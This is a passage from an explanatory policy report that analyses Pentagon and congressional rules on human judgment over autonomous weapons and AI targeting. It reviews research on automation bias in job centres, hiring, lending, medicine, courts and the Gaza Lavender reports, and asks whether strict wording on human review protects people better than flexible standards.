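EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticised NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. "Removing guardrails" fairly describes what happened to the framework, but it does not fit Directive 3000.09. An order to update the directive does not suspend it, so the 2023 text applies until the department replaces it.

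### After the deadline

The 3 September deadline passed without a published update. The department may have missed the deadline, or issued an update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, so part of the new policy could be secret even if the directive is public.

The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, did not want to wait for that notice and wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS. He feared that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

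Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told the site that he and his colleagues had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is more reassuring about reliability than about human judgment, because a commander has a strong reason to reject a missile that might turn back on friendly forces but less reason to reject one that works well without an operator.

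When a new text appears, the sentence about "appropriate levels of human judgment" may be its least informative part. The department could keep that sentence and still soften the directive by adding exemptions from senior review, loosening the waiver, or deleting the definition of a "specific target group". That definition keeps an aircraft that searches for tanks subject to senior review.

### "Always in the loop"

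In June 2026, while the update was pending, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, in line with its policies, the military keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive contains no such rule. It provides for weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator". The statement is also wrong about practice, since the Navy's Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without approval for each shot.

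The statement can be read more charitably if the "critical" decision is the one to send an aircraft on a mission or to switch a gun to automatic. A person does make that decision, and is in the loop of the mission as a whole in the same way that Crootof and colleagues' elevator passenger is in the loop. But on this reading the statement is true of nearly any weapon that somebody has ordered into action, and the public learns very little from it about who chooses the targets.

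The official's remark to a journalist cannot amend the directive. If the Pentagon enforced it literally, it would make the policy far stricter and have to turn off its automatic defences. The remark is more likely to spread the misunderstanding that Colonel Pelini voiced in 2021, so even reissuing the 2023 text unchanged could look like a softening.

The official was more accurate in saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That matches the directive, but it concerns who is accountable for an attack, and a person can be held accountable even if software chose the attack.

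### Software that proposes targets

Much of the AI in recent operations has been software that helps people find and choose targets, and the weapons that strike those targets may be ordinary. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war against Iran in 2026. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, although many officers could have been working at once.

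Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only suggests targets. For example, a program might analyze satellite images and suggest buildings to bomb. An officer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and a pilot or a guided missile carries out the attack. Nothing in this sequence both selects and attacks a target without a person, so none of it counts as an autonomous weapon.

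Which rules apply depends partly on where the software runs. If it is built into a missile battery, where it identifies possible targets and shows them to the crew, the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon. The battery does not need senior review but must meet the directive's standards for human judgment, testing and clear controls. If the same software runs on a headquarters computer that supplies target lists to the whole force, it looks more like an intelligence tool, and those standards may not apply to it.

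In a hypothetical case, a headquarters program proposes 300 buildings as targets in a day, and one officer reviews them in an eight-hour shift, with 96 seconds for each. In another, an unmanned aircraft with no operator would attack three vehicles it finds in a defined area. The directive requires senior review of the aircraft but may place no requirements on the program. This difference makes sense if the officer has good information and rejects many proposals, because a person is then choosing the targets. But if the officer approves all 300, the program has in effect chosen far more targets than the aircraft.

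The Pentagon could read the directive more broadly without amending it. The Pentagon's general dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and all the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. Software that a unit cannot fight without might qualify as related equipment. This reading would be hard to limit, since maps, radios and weather forecasts also help a unit to attack.

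*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department's rule should define the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) agrees that the definitions have a critical gap but, as its title indicates, favours a more limited fix. CSIS's wider definition would tighten the rule by covering more decisions. It would also mean heavier reviews for programs that commanders update often, unless the department limited it to software whose output leads directly to an attack.

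The 2023 version of the directive added tests and ethical principles for AI in weapons, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it says the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The directive does not cover AI that helps people use weapons but is not itself part of a weapon.

Members of Congress and outside critics took up that gap during the year. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

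### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress had begun by asking for information. According to Lawfare, section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and gives Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis. A provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving requirements of Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon and give the waiver's reason and duration. It can include a classified annex, so the public may still not hear of the waiver.

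In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put rules on human judgment into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, under rules that the Pentagon could not change alone.

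The draft would write the directive's central phrase into law by requiring that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To give these phrases content, it requires that systems

- allow human operators to supervise them,
- include ways to intervene or to end an operation,
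- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control,
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data,
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets, and
- comply with the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy.

Some of these conditions are stricter than the 2023 directive. The directive can allow Horowitz's air-to-air missile, which nobody can call back once communications fail. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon would have to explain how such a missile allows supervision and manual control. It might reply that the missile allows both whenever communications work. The draft could be read strictly, as requiring a human on the loop for every covered weapon, or loosely, as requiring only the equipment that would let a human supervise it.

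"Ultimate human responsibility" is the more doubtful addition. It resembles the wording of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, whose amendment to the defense bill was meant to ensure that humans "retain authority over lethal use of force", according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But authority and responsibility are different. A general who authorises a week of autonomous strikes can bear ultimate responsibility for all of them without choosing a single target. The phrase would do more to stop the Pentagon from blaming a software error than to make anyone look at a target before a strike.

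The draft also covers software that is not a weapon. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The standard would then apply for the first time to the 96-second reviews at the hypothetical headquarters. It is unclear whether those reviews would meet it, because the draft does not specify what human judgment in planning must involve.

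Two further provisions might help answer such questions over time. The draft would make the existing senior review a statutory duty, which the department could not remove by rewriting the directive. It would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If operators of one weapon kept failing to stop mistaken attacks in time, the repository could show that the weapon's controls did not work in practice. The Pentagon's testing office would have to verify that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

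*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) credits senators with progress but finds important gaps in the protection of civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to keep robust guardrails in the final bill. Despite his trust in the military, Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with a law making humans central to decisions about force.

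### The bills in December 2026

None of this was law in early December 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A consolidated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Any rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only once both chambers have passed the same text and the president has signed it.

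The Pentagon has meanwhile been preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' separate drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Officials want Congress to grant it special authorities but wrote that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate committee's draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If the command's plans succeed, the directive's exemptions and officials' interpretation of "appropriate" will apply to far more weapons.

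### Nuclear weapons keep an explicit human role

Directive 3000.09 avoids the phrase "in the loop", but American policy on nuclear weapons has used it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress then stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 adds a prohibition.

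| Text | What it covers | Human role | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | A human in the loop | Policy, which a later administration can replace |
| Defence act for 2025 | Executing the president's decisions | Positive human actions | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | AI may not make it | Ban, if enacted |

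The Senate ban, the newest text, would have the greatest legal force but the narrowest scope. For example, if software concluded from radar data that enemy missiles were on their way, the president would have only a few minutes to respond. The posture review requires a human in the loop for such a warning because it is critical to informing the president. The Senate ban would not apply, since the software only reports an attack and the president still decides how to respond. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

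Treating nuclear weapons more strictly than conventional ones is defensible. The military argues that it needs autonomy against swarms of fast missiles and when radio links are jammed, because waiting for an operator could mean losing a ship. A nuclear launch is a single decision with irreversible effects, so any harm from requiring a person is small compared with the damage a mistaken launch would do. But the nuclear rules share a weakness with other in-the-loop rules. None of these texts specifies how much time or information the human must have, so a president with four minutes and one computer-generated assessment would count as being in the loop.

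NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It rescinded the 2024 framework, which was one of the documents that stated the in-the-loop rule, but it did not revoke the posture review and could not repeal the statute.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly that military decisions involving AI should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Involve" is a much weaker word than "control", since a commander who orders an autonomous aircraft into a war zone is involved in what it does there. Reuters published Bessent's account on Friday 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still weakening the mandate for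 an instrument on autonomous weapons.

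## What required human review does in practice

People lose little when a review requirement is softened if the stricter rule produced only nominal review. If a clerk confirms a loan refusal in ten seconds, the applicant loses almost nothing when the legislature stops requiring the clerk's review. Researchers have studied how clerks, recruiters, doctors and judges handle software's recommendations, and the results vary with who the reviewers are and what they stand to lose by disagreeing.

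### Green's evidence against human oversight

Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do what the 41 policies he sorted expect of them. In London, for example, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People who override software often make the result worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

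The usual components of "meaningful" oversight did little better. Judges already have the authority to override the software, and explanations of how it works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green traces the difficulty to agencies asking staff to spot mistakes in software that was usually adopted because it predicts better than those staff do.

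Green surveyed the texts of 41 policies and reviewed other people's studies, so he did not observe any of the policies in use. He mentions an exception, a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Later evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine tested online workers who earned money by finishing tasks quickly and had no stake in the answer. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some experiments may therefore overstate how careless professional reviewers are.

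### Polish job centres, 2014–2019

Poland's job centres provide a detailed record of routine review. From 2014 they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help each person could apply for. About a third of people went into the lowest group, and the centres offered them almost nothing. The software chose a group based on a person's 24 answers, and a clerk could accept or change the result.

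Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites early ministry figures showing that clerks changed only 0.58 per cent of the categories the computer assigned, although 49.3 per cent of the clerks had changed at least one.

Clerks seem to have held back from changing the software's categories because disagreeing took more effort and carried more risk than agreeing. They had to type in a justification for each change, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Trust in the software doesn't seem to explain their reluctance. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, reports that 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

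Counsellors had little time to reconsider decisions. In 2014, each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

The override rate understates the clerks' influence, though, because they could affect a category before the software calculated it. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so some clerks recorded it as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, call such workarounds "invisible discretionary practices". According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, many clerks let the computer decide, while others treated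 its result as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the person wanted.

The clerks used their judgment, but mostly where neither the unemployed person nor a supervisor could check it. The ministry advised clerks to hide the answer choices, and the unemployed had no right to appeal their category.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

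The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well. The researchers warned the professionals who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

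Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than chance.

That slight influence still changed who was chosen overall. Participants without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. A regulator who looked only at how often these reviewers disagreed with the AI would have thought them very independent, even though they passed on its bias.

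The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, but participants were paid small amounts to choose from short tables of characteristics, and no rejected applicant could complain. Another of the paper's conclusions, that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices, is less well supported because, in its analysis, personal preferences affected choices equally with and without AI.

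The AI's influence seems to have been stronger in an American hiring experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the personnel management magazine HRD.

### How many errors reviewers catch

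If a clerk never overrules the software, the clerk may be inattentive or the software may be excellent. Researchers can test which is true by planting errors in the software's output. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with AI assessments of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct, so they often seem to have noticed a problem without acting on it.

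With error rates like these, even attentive review can do harm. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers with the same detection rates, who reverse every decision they disagree with, would correct 44 errors and miss 56. They would also reverse 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so total errors would rise from 100 to 146. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 19 per cent of cases. Reviewing refusals might be worthwhile below that level if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval.

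Reviewers can do very badly when they see a wrong answer before forming their own opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Expertise in the task is therefore not enough to protect a reviewer. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures cannot be used to predict mistakes in a real clinic.

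*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than people who saw none. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much.

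The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work, which fits the Polish experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the simple remedy of requiring a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. It also lists having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the recommendation, limiting their workload, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. A law that only requires a human decision does not guarantee any of these measures.

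Well-designed tools can improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for checking debt cases in which a court rules against a defendant who has not responded to the claim. The tool cited evidence for each legal requirement. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed. But reviewers can check a balance against a document, which they cannot do for a prediction about whether an applicant will repay a loan.

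Judges do not approve everything a tool recommends. In Kentucky, they changed their decisions in response to a risk tool at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the first randomised field trial of a legal decision aid, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. It also cites evidence that such tools lose influence over time, and argues that this should ease fears of automation bias. These findings are reassuring about judges' independence but not about the quality of their decisions, since Green's evidence suggests that many of their overrides did harm. Judges also have much more freedom to disagree than the Polish clerks, who had five minutes per interview while a ministry recorded every change they made.

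### Seconds per target

Accounts of nominal review in war come mainly from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and at one point listed 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers reportedly spent only seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. The Conversation quotes one source who "would invest 20 seconds for each target". According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, Abraham also reported that officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence, even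 though the military knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

If these accounts are accurate, the officers' check that a target was male could not have caught a male civilian wrongly marked as a militant, even if they had spent longer on it. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the accounts. According to The Cove, they described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said that their systems aid human analysis without replacing it, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". The Conversation quotes an IDF statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF reject "outright" the claim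 that the tools serve a policy of mass killing.

Fortune could not verify what the unnamed officers said. The IDF's statement about independent examinations describes what analysts are supposed to do, but not how long they took or how many targets they rejected. The published accounts therefore cannot establish a typical review time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried checks probably resulted from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. A rule that only requires human approval does not limit that pressure or fatigue.

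Software can also influence a decision before it reaches the human. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that operators keep their formal authority while AI ranks and filters what they see and the pace of operations leaves them less time to think. They offer no measurements. They also write that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, a misreading that persists even in the military's own schools.

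More time and attention would not prevent every mistake, because human approval is a weak check if all the reviewer's information supports the same error. In August 2009 Ray Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still wants humans to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because he thinks software cannot judge intent. But he adds that the outcome might have been different if an AI system had flagged contradictions in his information.

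### Does a strict requirement give false assurance?

One argument for softer wording is that strict requirements for human decision-making reassure the public without protecting anyone, so flexible standards with testing and accountability would be better. Horowitz's case for dropping terms such as "human in the loop" is partly a military version of this argument. The argument has three premises: that required review is often ineffective, that people mistake it for effective protection, and that the flexible alternative would protect them better.

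There is good evidence of ineffective review. Clerks in Poland could change a category but rarely did, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment passed on an AI's bias even though they often ignored its advice. But the default-judgment study shows that review can work when people have suitable tools and a task they can check. Poor review may therefore be a reason to improve the process rather than relax the rule.

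Green's best example of false assurance is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it has to be accurate, which a judge's discretion cannot ensure.

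Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who review a system's output. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. These cases make it plausible that human review gives false assurance, but they don't show how often it does, or that the court or the police would have rejected the software if no human had been reviewing its output.

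The weakest premise is that a flexible standard would do better, which Green does not argue. He rejects letting governments rely on software alone, and wants an agency to justify each system in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. These requirements are far more demanding than a rule that a person must decide. Anyone who cites his findings in favour of softer wording should also say what would replace these safeguards.

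Testing and accountability rules can also have little effect in practice. New York City's hiring law relies on audits, but few employers have published any, and by 2019 the Pentagon had apparently not required senior review for any weapon. A law can require both a human decision and proof that the human improves the result.

### Can people use the words to demand more?

Defenders of strict wording can accept that human review is often poor in practice. They argue that the wording still matters because courts, staff and the people affected can use it to demand better review. This argument holds only if strict wording supports claims that softer wording would not, people can prove those claims, and winning them improves the review.

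The Uber and SCHUFA judgments support the argument's first step, because judges applying Article 22 examined how decisions were actually made, despite a formal review in Uber and a formal division of labour in SCHUFA. The Uber drivers would probably have lost under the softer test for Britain's intelligence services, which requires only that a human had an opportunity to influence the decision.

Regulators can also build on strict wording. A Dutch consultation document, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats the components of meaningful intervention as also relevant to the review that people may request after a lawful automated decision. If regulators enforced this, companies could not satisfy a request for human intervention by having someone glance at the decision for ten seconds.

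In Poland, by contrast, critics of a system for profiling unemployed people succeeded through legal rules on data and transparency. The profiling law gave unemployed people no right to human intervention. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

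It is hard to prove that a human review was inadequate. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is often unclear what an unbiased result would have been, so expert testimony appears, for now, to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a reviewer. Few rejected loan applicants could pay for an expert. The Uber drivers avoided this problem because the appeal court expected Uber to show that its review had substance. The burden of proof may therefore matter as much as whether the law requires "meaningful" involvement.

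Staff may also find it hard to overrule a system even when the law lets them, especially if their managers discourage it. Polish clerks had explicit permission to overrule the computer but feared the consequences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

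The argument is weaker for weapons, since someone harmed by an autonomous weapon can hardly use an internal Pentagon directive to demand a better review. Wording may still help the officers who make decisions. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to approve a target proposed by an ally's AI, and no published standard for what to check. It suggests procedures such as requiring a second approver for riskier strikes and asking whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. An officer could cite such a procedure when refusing to approve a strike in a hurry, but would find it harder to cite a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment."

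The least tested claim is that legal demands improve later reviews. The drivers' victories over Uber do not show whether its staff caught more mistakes afterward. A company that loses such a case might examine complaints more carefully, or it might just keep better records of the same superficial review.

### The same system under two wordings

Most of these studies change the software, the advice or the way people see it, but not the legal rule. They can therefore show that a particular kind of review fails, but not whether a softer rule would make it worse.

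A better study would compare the same system under two legal wordings. For example, a bank might use one lending program in Paris under the EU's Article 22 and in London under the new British articles. Researchers could plant known errors among the refusals in both offices, then count how many errors staff corrected before the decisions took effect and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed. They could also track complaints to see how many wrongful refusals the bank later reversed.

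| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Staff catch equally few errors, and equally few complaints succeed | The softer wording costs applicants little |
| Staff catch equally few errors, but more complaints succeed under the stricter wording | The words help people after the decision |
| Staff catch more errors under the stricter wording | The stricter rule improves the review itself |
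| The bank tests its software less under the stricter wording, and more wrongful refusals survive | The human requirement gives false assurance |

London and Paris also differ in their courts, regulators and customers. To separate the effect of the wording from those differences, researchers would need records from before Britain changed its law in February 2026. They could avoid this problem in a laboratory experiment by randomly choosing which reviewers to tell that they must decide and which to tell that they may intervene. But the experiment could not show how a court would interpret either phrase five years later, or whether a manager would punish staff for acting on it.

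Counting errors also misses some effects of requiring a human decision. The requirement might deter an agency from buying a doubtful system, leaving no decisions to study. And an applicant may value the chance to explain a missed payment to a person, even if the application is still rejected.
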